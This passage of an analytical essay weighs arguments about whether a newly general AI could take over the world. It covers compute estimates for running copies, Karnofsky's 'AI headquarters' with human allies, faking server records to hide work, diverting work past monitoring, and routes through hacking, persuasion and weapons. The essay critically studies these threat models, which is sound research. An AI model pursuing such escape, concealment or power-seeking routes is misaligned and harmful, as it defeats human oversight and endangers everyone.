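- an AI that gets online without permission and pays a human to put the ingredients together;
- an AI that can handle people like machinery, for which any two-way conversation is enough.

He also estimated that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do it too. He was explaining why humanity could not simply decide not to build such systems. The estimate also implies that the first dangerous AI would have five competitors within two years, and presumably its first competitor sooner.

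Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through the list point by point in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The claim that an AI with sufficiently high capabilities could easily take over was among those they agreed with most. One member agreed but noted that the claim depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". Another thought the answer depended on the width of the channel and on how carefully people monitored the system. This member could imagine a takeover by an AI that produced only text, if many people had become used to deferring to its advice, but doubted the mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind. One of the eight did not think a sharp left turn was very likely.

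Christiano also conceded in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he objected to the order of events. By the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, he thought, other AIs would have either killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. All of these people accepted that some level of ability is enough for a takeover. They disagreed about whether an AI that had only just become general would be close to that level, and about what the rest of the world would look like by then.

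### From general to overwhelming

Every healthy adult is past the generality threshold, yet no one has taken over the world through generality alone. Generality makes an AI comparable to a person, so to overwhelm humanity it would also need something else, such as far greater skill or speed, a very large number of copies, or opportunities that everyone else has missed.

Bensinger gave the fullest list of such additions in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He expected an AI that could do all the hard sciences to vastly outperform humans, either immediately or very soon. Go programs had quickly overtaken the best players, and he thought it would be weird if science were different. People can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads, while an AI might consider thousands of mathematical structures at once and notice connections that no human could. Engineers can also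 optimize an AI for science, which evolution never selected brains for. More hardware makes software more capable, and since running an AI takes far less computing power than training it, its owner can run many copies.

Bensinger thought that any one of several such advantages would be enough to take AI well past human level, and that an AI would stay close to human level for long only if its abilities fell within a narrow range. This is a good argument that AI will not stop at human ability, but a much weaker one for his next conclusion, that superior science would confer a decisive advantage. Pocket calculators are vastly better than any person at arithmetic, but this gives them no power. Some of the advantages also take time to exploit, because engineers have to do the optimizing and someone has to supply the hardware. Rivals can do both in the meantime.

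Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputed the step from intelligence to power, arguing that people wrongly attribute human power to individual intelligence. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can summon drinks from across the oceans. Bob is better off because many generations passed on what they worked out, and because institutions help millions of strangers cooperate. In her view, an AI with only human-level intelligence, and without that knowledge or those institutions, would achieve next to nothing.

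But an AI does have much of humanity's shared knowledge, since it can read what people have written. Grace herself guessed that AIs would be better than humans at drawing on that knowledge and at coordinating. She was less sure that they would pick up what people learn by living and working in a society, or the unwritten knowledge in a factory.

Her argument about scale is harder to answer. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. Whether a slightly superhuman AI could quickly invent better weapons than humanity has should therefore be judged by comparing it with a hundred thousand people rather than with one. The comparison changes if the AI can run enough fast copies of itself to form its own workforce.

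Grace also gave an exception in a footnote. Suppose mathematical problems come in levels, and several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Adding more people who can reach level 9 doesn't get a level 10 problem solved. The first AI to solve one would therefore surpass all of human society on that measure, even if it were only slightly better than the best human.

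The danger from sudden generality therefore depends heavily on whether taking over the world mainly requires insight or labor. If the AI needs one insight that no human could have had, it might get ahead of everyone without a large workforce. But if it needs a vast amount of ordinary work, as building the atomic bomb did, brilliance saves only part of the effort. Yudkowsky's protein factory is dangerous because nearly all the difficulty is in the design, whereas equipping an army takes mostly ordinary work, even with excellent designs.

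There also has to be an insight to find. Grace called the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and pointed out that some tasks have very little. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, or design a fork that is twice as good. Weather is chaotic, so a better forecaster probably could not predict it much further ahead. She expected more headroom in tasks limited by the speed of thinking, or where people use clumsy methods, and guessed that there was a lot overall. In a contest, though, an AI needs only to be better than its opponent, even if both are close to perfect play.

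People also become more capable as their AI tools improve. Grace noted that an AI artist of late 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human of 2022 who had the new image generators. An AI that crosses the generality threshold will face people equipped with the best systems from just before it. The AI's advantage over them may be modest if those systems are good tools, but the systems will not help much if, as Soares thought, almost everything useful lies beyond the threshold.

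Some of Grace's other evidence is less convincing. She observed that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. But hardly any of these people are trying to seize control, and the differences among humans may be tiny compared with the difference between a human and an advanced AI. Grace anticipated the second objection, answering that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which is within the range of estimates for the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. This shows that human skill varies a lot, but not how much power a much larger difference would bring.

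She argued that a group of AIs slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while a group as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. A newly general AI would fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell where just from knowing that it is general.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Human dominance over chimpanzees is good evidence that general intelligence can eventually bring enormous power, but poor evidence that one general mind can get that power alone. Humans outcompeted other animals as a species, over thousands of generations, by accumulating what individuals learned. A reader of Soares's essay commented that individual humans can't "FOOM" but humanity did, probably first with language and again with writing. The nearest parallel would be a population of AIs that gradually outgrows humanity.

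Two features of AI weaken this objection. Many copies of a single model can form a population, and they might work together more reliably than people do. AIs can also skip much of the slow accumulation of knowledge, because that knowledge already exists in writing.

However, people and rival AIs can study the same internet as the newly general AI, and often its inventions too. Chimpanzees could not read human books or copy human tools, so whatever humans learned widened the gap between the two species. To dominate people and rival AIs as humans dominate chimpanzees, the AI would have to build up knowledge that they lack and stay ahead while they learn from what it does.

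In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope used the point about culture to explain why the human jump happened. When an animal dies, its offspring inherit its genes but almost nothing of what it learned. Pope estimated that a brain adjusting itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. If culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope argued that brains had been improving smoothly, and that human ability took off when culture overcame this unusual limit on passing on learning.

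Pope argued that AI developers have no comparable bottleneck left to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model, which learns from human culture from the start. He still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AIs came to do AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. AI research by AIs is recursive self-improvement, so Pope attributed to self-improvement much of what Soares thought generality could do alone.

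Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Pope in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Byrnes agreed that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thought Pope had focused on how people generate ideas and pass them on, and had left out how they select the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will know more mathematics at the end, even without any new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. Experiments matter too, but scientists use the same judgment to choose which experiments are worth running, so some get far more out of each measurement than others.

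Byrnes thought that the AI models available to the public in January 2025 could not yet select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. An AI that could do so might advance as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond ancient Egypt's. It would do this by learning, as the mathematicians do, without having to redesign itself. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such an AI because software can check whether a proof is correct. Taking over the world would require good judgment in fields such as military strategy, where no such check exists.

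Byrnes thought the transition would probably be more gradual than a single training run and might last a couple of years. Yudkowsky had estimated that five other actors would catch up with the leader in about the same time.

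## Turning general ability into material power (2022 to 2026)

A newly general AI can become more powerful by running as more copies, even if nobody changes its algorithms. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, built on this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs with roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He compared them to skilled humans on another planet, as numerous as the people on Earth, trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He assumed that the AIs would cooperate against people and left their motives for later posts.

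### How many copies could run

The chips that trained an AI can afterwards run a great many copies of it:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per copy per year)

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Language models process text and generate both their reasoning and their answers as tokens. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

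Karnofsky left out tokens and used an estimate of the computing a human-level AI would need per second. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, adjusted them for an AI that arrives around 2036, and assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for running one copy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more chips and soon number in the billions.

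Current training runs are much smaller than he assumed. OpenAI used nearly 10^27 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Running a copy is probably cheaper than he assumed too. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and it matched tokens to human work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work. A copy that never stops does three such days' work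 every 24 hours. With 10^27 FLOP of training compute, the formula gives:

| How tokens compare with human work | FLOP per token | Tokens per copy per year | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 100 billion | 263 million | 38 million |
| Human thinking speed | 600 billion | 263 million | 6.3 million |
| Software tasks, fewest tokens | 100 billion | 876 million | 11 million |
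| Software tasks, most tokens | 600 billion | 8.76 billion | 190,000 |

The lowest result is roughly the number of people employed by one very large company, and the highest is roughly the population of Poland. Karnofsky's figure was about eight times the highest result and 1,600 times the lowest. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, every number in the last column falls by a factor of ten. The cost per token is also an estimate for GPT-5, and a larger model would cost more to run.

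AI companies now own far more chips than they need for one training run. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that all the AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027 could run enough copies of the best models to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a model that needs less compute, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once.

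Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies is therefore about right for the whole industry, and nearly a decade earlier than he assumed, but it is far too high for a single AI that has only the chips it was trained on. To run that many copies, the AI would have to get onto other companies' chips, many of which run competing models.

These estimates measure hours of work, not its quality. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. An AI past the generality threshold would presumably meet that standard, which would make the comparison with workers more literal.

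Karnofsky also expected the copies to find ways to use chips more efficiently, which would allow more copies to run and find further efficiencies. That is a form of recursive self-improvement, so an AI whose algorithms stay fixed couldn't rely on it. It would need more chips to run more copies, and chips are scarce. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging. Even an AI with plenty of money would have to outbid them or wait, so stealing computing time would probably be quicker.

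### Whose work the copies do

Most copies of an AI would spend their time on work their owners gave them. In her 2022 counterarguments, Grace pointed out that the total amount of AI thinking matters less than the part that goes towards the AIs' own goals, particularly seizing power. To use invented numbers, if 10 million copies could secretly divert 1% of their work, they would have the equivalent of 100,000 workers, about as many as the Manhattan Project had. If good monitoring cut the share to 0.01%, they would have the equivalent of 1,000.

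Grace also doubted that useful work would bring AIs much power. People can gain power by selling their labor, but an AI's wages would go to its owner, and its opponents could buy most of its inventions. It might have no right to own property or sign contracts, and people would hesitate to give it important jobs because they could not verify its goals. She noted that arguments similar to those for AI risk would imply that corporations are an existential threat. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from humanity's and do things that no individual could, but people keep them under some control.

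Karnofsky had already suggested how AIs might get around some of these obstacles. They would try to set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. Human allies could own it on paper. The AIs might recruit these allies with money, threats, deception or a sincere promise to treat them well after a takeover. Alternatively, AIs might get into their own company's servers and fake the records to appear to be doing profitable work while pursuing their own plans.

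This is a good reply to the point about legal rights, because anyone investigating would find an ordinary business with a human owner. It also weakens the comparison with corporations, since a company's employees can refuse an order or report a crime, while copies of one misaligned AI might do neither. But the AI's allies and suppliers would still be people, and any of them could expose it.

Karnofsky also considered a more cautious world, in which people allow only a few human-level AIs to run. He thought this might be even more dangerous, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto the many unused chips with little competition. In 2026 companies compete fiercely for chips, so an escaped AI would more often have to displace a paying customer, who might notice.

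### Routes to power

The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking what materials each route to world domination requires, how long it takes and what could counter it. By its definition, an advantage is decisive only if its holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, so a very destructive attack could fall well short. The essay argues that the first dangerous technology an AI develops will probably be one that people have already imagined. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one, because he knew that radioactive decay releases a great deal of energy.

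Breaking into computer systems has the fewest physical requirements, since the AI needs only chips to run on and a network connection. It could gain computing power, money and secrets this way. AI is already good at parts of this work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one test GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use similar models to find and repair flaws first, and they can keep backups and disconnect their most important machines from all networks. The political scientist Alex Weisiger wrote in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had a strong incentive to try. But an AI planning a takeover might prefer to leave the systems working and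 use them unnoticed.

To make money, an AI needs a market and someone to hold the account. Karnofsky mentioned trading and selling inventions, and thought AIs might build a "virtual economy" as large as the human one. Judging by Li and Bye's figures, reaching that size would probably take a while. If a fifth of the projected computing power served customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, or a few percent of world output, and the money would belong to the companies. Banks and governments can freeze accounts they find suspicious. Money also can't immediately buy things that manufacturers haven't made yet, such as next year's chips.

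To benefit from persuasion, an AI needs a way to reach people who control something useful. Weisiger did not believe that any message, however well worded, could make officials, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests, and he expected people to resist more stubbornly if they suspected AI propaganda. Such resistance would be a serious problem for an AI that had to win over a whole country, but one that needed a laboratory or a warehouse might have to persuade only a few people. Grace saw a constant risk that people would willingly give power to AIs that presented themselves as a suffering minority. Organizations can reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve any important action and by confirming unusual requests in person.

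New weapons and new kinds of manufacturing have the greatest physical requirements. An AI would need materials, energy, laboratories or factories, and people or robots to work in them. Governments can control the materials, inspect suppliers, and prepare medical and military defenses. Nuclear-armed states can also retaliate. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an attack on them is decisive only if it removes their ability or will to strike back, or if the attacker can withstand the damage. An AI with no citizens to protect might be harder to deter than a government, but a nuclear war would destroy many of the data centers and power stations it ran on.

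### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2014, Christiano estimated how much more productive a team would have to become to outcompete the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) that small groups have sometimes conquered much larger ones without such an advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, planning to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The city's inhabitants drove him out in 1520, inflicting heavy losses, but he returned the next year and won. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its emperor at a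 meeting and then governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, helped draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean. He had carried it out by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

Better technology helped all three men, but Kokotajlo did not think it fully explained their success. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of this kind of conquest. A more intelligent AI might have about as large an advantage over people. It might not need an army of robots, since it could advise one side in a human conflict and end up controlling the winners.

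The conquistadors also had a great deal of help. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war.

Disease may have mattered even more. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that disease was the main cause of the European victories in the Americas, citing the historian Alfred Crosby and the writers Charles Mann and Jared Diamond. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor, his successor and most of the other leaders before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought over the throne. In Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, Europeans could not conquer the interior until the late 19th century.

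Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories, and in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only ports, not the empires behind them, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

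The conquerors' cunning is also in some doubt, because much of the story comes from them. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. Kokotajlo denied that he had picked a few successes from many failures, but some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

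The cases support Kokotajlo's main claim that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, at least when its opponents are divided and some of them will fight on its side. They offer less support for a very quick takeover. Cortés needed two years and Afonso seven, and the Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572. The conquistadors could live off local food, whereas an AI depends on electricity and chips that its opponents may control.

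### Experiments, supply chains and war

Fast thinking speeds up only part of the work of inventing something. Suppose a new weapon takes ten rounds of design and testing, and each round needs four weeks of thought and three weeks of tests:

total time = rounds × (thinking time + testing time) = 10 × (4 + 3) = 70 weeks

If a design takes ten rounds of three-week tests, an AI that thinks 100 times faster still needs about 30 weeks. More copies can run more tests side by side, but they can't shorten a three-week test. To save much more time, the AI has to get the design right in fewer rounds. With three rounds, it would finish in about nine weeks. This is why the disagreement about whether an AI could build new technology almost without trial and error matters. Grace gave medicine as an example of a field where thinking is not the main bottleneck.

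Until an AI can do without human industry, it also depends on fuel deliveries, repairs and the long chain of specialized factories that make its chips. AI hardware is concentrated too, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. Karnofsky accepted that people might be able to attack or switch off the main sites if AIs revealed their intentions too early.

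The best reply is that an AI would not need a modern economy immediately after a takeover. A small group of machines with solar panels, batteries and a few capable robots could scavenge parts from abandoned buildings and slowly build an independent industry after humans had lost, perhaps over decades. This would work only if the robots could maintain themselves and their power supply without human help, and if any surviving people could not find and destroy them.

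In war, too, good planning has limits. Weisiger argued that competent opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany conquered France in 1940 with a clever deception, but if the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Even the best plan a superior AI could find would still be a gamble. Modern armies also spread out, hide, and soon find ways to counter new weapons. Soldiers in Ukraine, for example, use electronic jamming and simple nets against drones. Any effective weapon also becomes a target, so an army can fight only as fast as its factories replace what it loses.

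Weisiger mainly asked what a country would gain from having such an AI in its armed forces. A misaligned AI acting for itself would try to avoid open war against a prepared army, and might attack only after it had quietly gained control of important systems. He also observed that the United States had enough military force in Iraq and Afghanistan but still could not impose the government it wanted. This difficulty would matter less to an AI that did not need people's cooperation. His point that a new military AI would probably have unexpected blind spots applies even more strongly to an AI acting alone, because a government could learn from a failed operation and try again, while an AI that failed in its first attempt would have alerted everyone.

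Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, criticized the habit of jumping from advanced intelligence to catastrophe. They argued that each step in between needs its own evidence: a dangerous AI must have real-world effects, these must spread widely, and people must fail to intervene and then fail to recover. If there were six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all six happening would be about 26%.

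But these steps would probably not be independent, and Sienicki and Sienicki themselves warned against multiplying such factors together. An AI that broke into an organization's computers might obtain money, hide the evidence and weaken the response all at once. It could also wait for a good moment or switch to another route. This makes a takeover more likely than simple multiplication suggests, but anyone who predicts one still has to explain how the AI would get through each step.

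Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguished human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to regain control. This could happen gradually and without violence if companies and governments handed more and more decisions to AIs for convenience, until nobody could take them back.

### Weeks or years

An AI could plausibly steal computing power, open accounts and recruit its first helpers within days or weeks, because these tasks consist mostly of thinking and communicating. If people discovered this, they could still undo all of it by shutting down servers, freezing accounts and arresting the helpers.

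The only route that could plausibly be finished in weeks is a surprise attack with a weapon that existing facilities can produce. The AI would need existing access to those facilities, a weapon that worked with very little testing, and machines that could keep running without people. Arranging all this first would probably take many months. Yudkowsky's protein factory would remove most of these requirements, but only if an AI could design it with almost no experiments.

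The other routes probably need years. Military conquest depends on how fast factories can replace lost equipment, and buying enough industry to operate without people depends on how fast anyone can build it. Gradual disempowerment might meet the least resistance, but it would proceed only as fast as institutions give up authority. If a rival crossed the generality threshold six months after the first AI, none of these routes would be complete.

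## A sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI (2025)

An AI could shorten these conversion times by going far past human ability before any rival became general. Steven Byrnes (2025) argued in *Foom & Doom 1* that the first truly general AI will probably do this, and that it won't need recursive self-improvement. He expects a small group to find a new kind of AI that goes from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. The AI would then have the opportunity to kill everyone and run the world by itself.

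Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect superintelligence to come from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. He thinks LLMs will never reach it. He didn't defend this premise in the essay, saying only that everyone would find out quite soon. He instead expects superintelligence to come from an AI that learns roughly the way the human brain does, and in 2025 he guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away.

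### From obscurity to superintelligence

Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the design of the whole brain has to fit into the genome, which is rather small. Billions of people share that design, and they can learn industrial design or how to steer an unfamiliar robot without anyone re-engineering their brains. Byrnes expects a single AI design to be just as flexible.

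This is good evidence that a compact, general learning algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that engineers will get one working suddenly. Byrnes conceded that people seldom overlook a hugely profitable breakthrough for years, though he named a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

He also expects the new AI to need very little computing power. He guessed that one graphics card of the kind sold for video games could train an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and could run it afterwards. The training would take about a thousandth of the computing that LLM developers were using in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 at around that time with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new AI would need roughly

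2 × 10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

A single card might take many months to do this, so Byrnes expected researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-center chip. Each H100 can do at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, so ten of them would take about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he had in mind.

Byrnes also thought the research would be short, taking 0 to 30 person-years to get from a seemingly irrelevant AI to superintelligence. He attributed an estimate of millions of person-years to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which LLMs take over the work of improving AI.

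Byrnes's count starts only when the new AI does something impressive that LLMs can't, and the work before that point could take decades. He expects most of the difficulty to come in that earlier work, because a brain-like AI can't gain human skills easily by imitating human writing, as LLMs do. It has to work things out from scratch, like AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. If it can reach human level this way, he sees no reason for it to stop there. Its developers could also give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies of it.

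He therefore expected the change to take between zero and two years. Zero would mean that one training run passed both marks, perhaps within the same week. Byrnes imagined the resulting superintelligence as a million very fast copies of an improved von Neumann. If their training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, they might be unable to answer a question about it at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting they would understand it better than any human expert.

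In terms of Bostrom's relation, the takeoff in *AI 2027* is fast because AIs put rapidly growing effort into a problem that keeps getting harder. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to stay low from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so ordinary effort would be enough for a fast takeoff.

Byrnes thought self-improvement could still happen, but that it would only cut off the end of an already short period. Suppose 15 researchers have 30 person-years of work left, which would take them 24 months. If AI triples their pace after 18 months, they do the last six months of work in two and finish in month 20. Byrnes also thought Yudkowsky had put too much weight on AI becoming good at AI research. He believed an AI with that skill would already have a kind of competence that extends to every other field.

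### Gaining ability with the same design

Byrnes uses human history to explain how an AI could become vastly more capable while its design stayed the same. Over the past 100,000 years, people went from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons, though their brains stayed basically the same and nobody gave them new training material. They also didn't breed more intelligent descendants, which would have been the human equivalent of recursive self-improvement.

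An AI's learning algorithm is the procedure that changes it in response to experience. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are adjustable numbers. The algorithm can stay fixed while the weights keep changing. Byrnes's mathematicians in their closed building learn this way. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he added that a learner's judgment can also improve, even if nobody supplies the right answers. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important, so they start each new problem with more knowledge and a better idea of what to try.

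LLMs mostly don't learn like this yet. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and the model can use new information only within its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The next model is better mainly because its developer changed the training or the data.

Human history also shows that accumulating knowledge can be very slow. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that even a million geniuses in a data center would need a while to go far beyond present knowledge. Byrnes would answer that a million copies of an AI, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, do 100 million person-years of thinking in a year. But at one chip per copy, they need a million chips, and the researchers who trained the AI may have only ten. The AI would have to obtain the rest before it could think on that scale, and much of its work would still have to wait for experiments.

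### Free energy

To explain how the AI would get those chips, and everything else it needed, Byrnes borrowed the term "free energy", which he traces to Yudkowsky by way of Christiano. It means opportunities to gain power that nobody has used yet. Examples are a profitable trade that no one has made, a chip that no one has hacked or secured, and a person whom no one has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. A superintelligence might find a great deal of free energy in a world where an average person would find none.

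Christiano hoped that aligned AIs would use up the free energy before a misaligned AI could use it to grow explosively. Byrnes doubted there would be time. He compared the free energy that a new superintelligence would find to a pile of gunpowder the size of Mount Everest, which would burn within months and probably not in a controlled way.

Byrnes also considered a slower path, in which AIs of mediocre human ability spread around the world for a couple of years, genius-level AIs follow for another couple of years, and superintelligence arrives only after that. He claimed that at least one of these three steps would unlock enough free energy for the new AI to crush everything that came before it, and that the same would be true with five steps.

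A little arithmetic shows how far this can be pushed. If ability grows by a factor of G in n steps, then

largest step ≥ G^(1/n)

If ability grows a millionfold in three steps, at least one step must be hundredfold or larger. With five steps, the largest must be at least 16-fold, and with 20, each could be a doubling. Byrnes is therefore right that a few intermediate steps would still leave a very large jump somewhere, but enough steps would not. He acknowledged this, and said that avoiding such a jump would require far more gradualism than he found plausible.

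Real ability isn't a single number, and even a 16-fold jump might not be decisive. The older AIs could have far more chips, as well as owners with police forces and armies. Byrnes expected an early advantage to grow, because the first AI to steal some chips could use them to try to steal more. That would work only until the owners noticed or another AI made the same jump.

### Would a weaker version come first?

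Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster of chips to train an AI that automates big parts of AI research. If so, the takeoff would involve recursive self-improvement, and a large company would be in the lead. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would get from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. This scenario is the most extreme form of Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years.

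Greenblatt also thought developers would combine the new method with LLMs, or with imitation of human data, to get something useful sooner. Byrnes answered that imitation would hold a brain-like learner back. For example, someone who doesn't understand a remark learns more by asking what it means than by automatically repeating it. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because imitation only has to make the early systems useful enough for people to notice them, invest in them and prepare, even if it doesn't help the final system.

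Another reader supposed that the brain relies on 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. A few of them might be enough for a weak or very expensive general AI, and the others could take years to find. Byrnes replied that an AI with only a few would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so it would seem irrelevant. Someone else compared the problem to copying a steam engine part by part, where nothing may move until the last part is in place. That could happen if researchers reverse-engineer the brain, but if they invent their own version, they will more likely build a series of cruder AIs first, as the inventors of steam engines did with their engines.

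Byrnes's estimate that the AI could run on one gaming card is the easiest of his numbers to challenge. A reader calculated that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would fill 100 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Even with a hundredth as many connections and only two bits for each, an AI would need 250 gigabytes, while a top gaming card has 32. This is a serious problem for the single-card estimate but a smaller one for the forecast as a whole, because about 1,250 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold the full 100 terabytes, and many companies could rent that many. But fewer groups could build an AI that needed so much hardware, and it would be harder to hide.

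In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his essay about the history of LLMs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimated that, apart from the adoption of a well-tuned transformer (the network design that LLMs use), changes to the core learning algorithm had made training only about ten times more efficient since 2018. This estimate counts against the common view that LLMs improved through a long series of better algorithms, which would suggest that a new kind of AI needs a long series too.

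Byrnes relied heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced important innovations in small models to see how much each contributed, and could account for less than a factor of ten. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the total gain came from innovations that help more as developers use more computing power. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued from experience that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need little computing power and no human data to imitate, so he thinks its developers would have few improvements of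 these kinds left to make.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points the other way. It estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the computing power needed to match an earlier model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Better data may explain much of this drop, so the estimate doesn't clearly contradict Byrnes, who didn't consider the history of LLMs strong evidence for either side. The finding about scale could also count against his small group, because if the new algorithm worked better with more computing power, the companies with the largest data centers would gain the most from it.

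### Cheap to build, easy to copy

Byrnes's low estimates make a fast takeoff more likely, but they also shorten the first AI's lead. He expects the crucial research to appear openly on the internet, and thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world would have the means to train a superintelligence once the method was known. Suppose a company learns of the idea when 30 person-years of work remain, and puts 300 engineers on it. If they could divide the work perfectly, they would need

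30 ÷ 300 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

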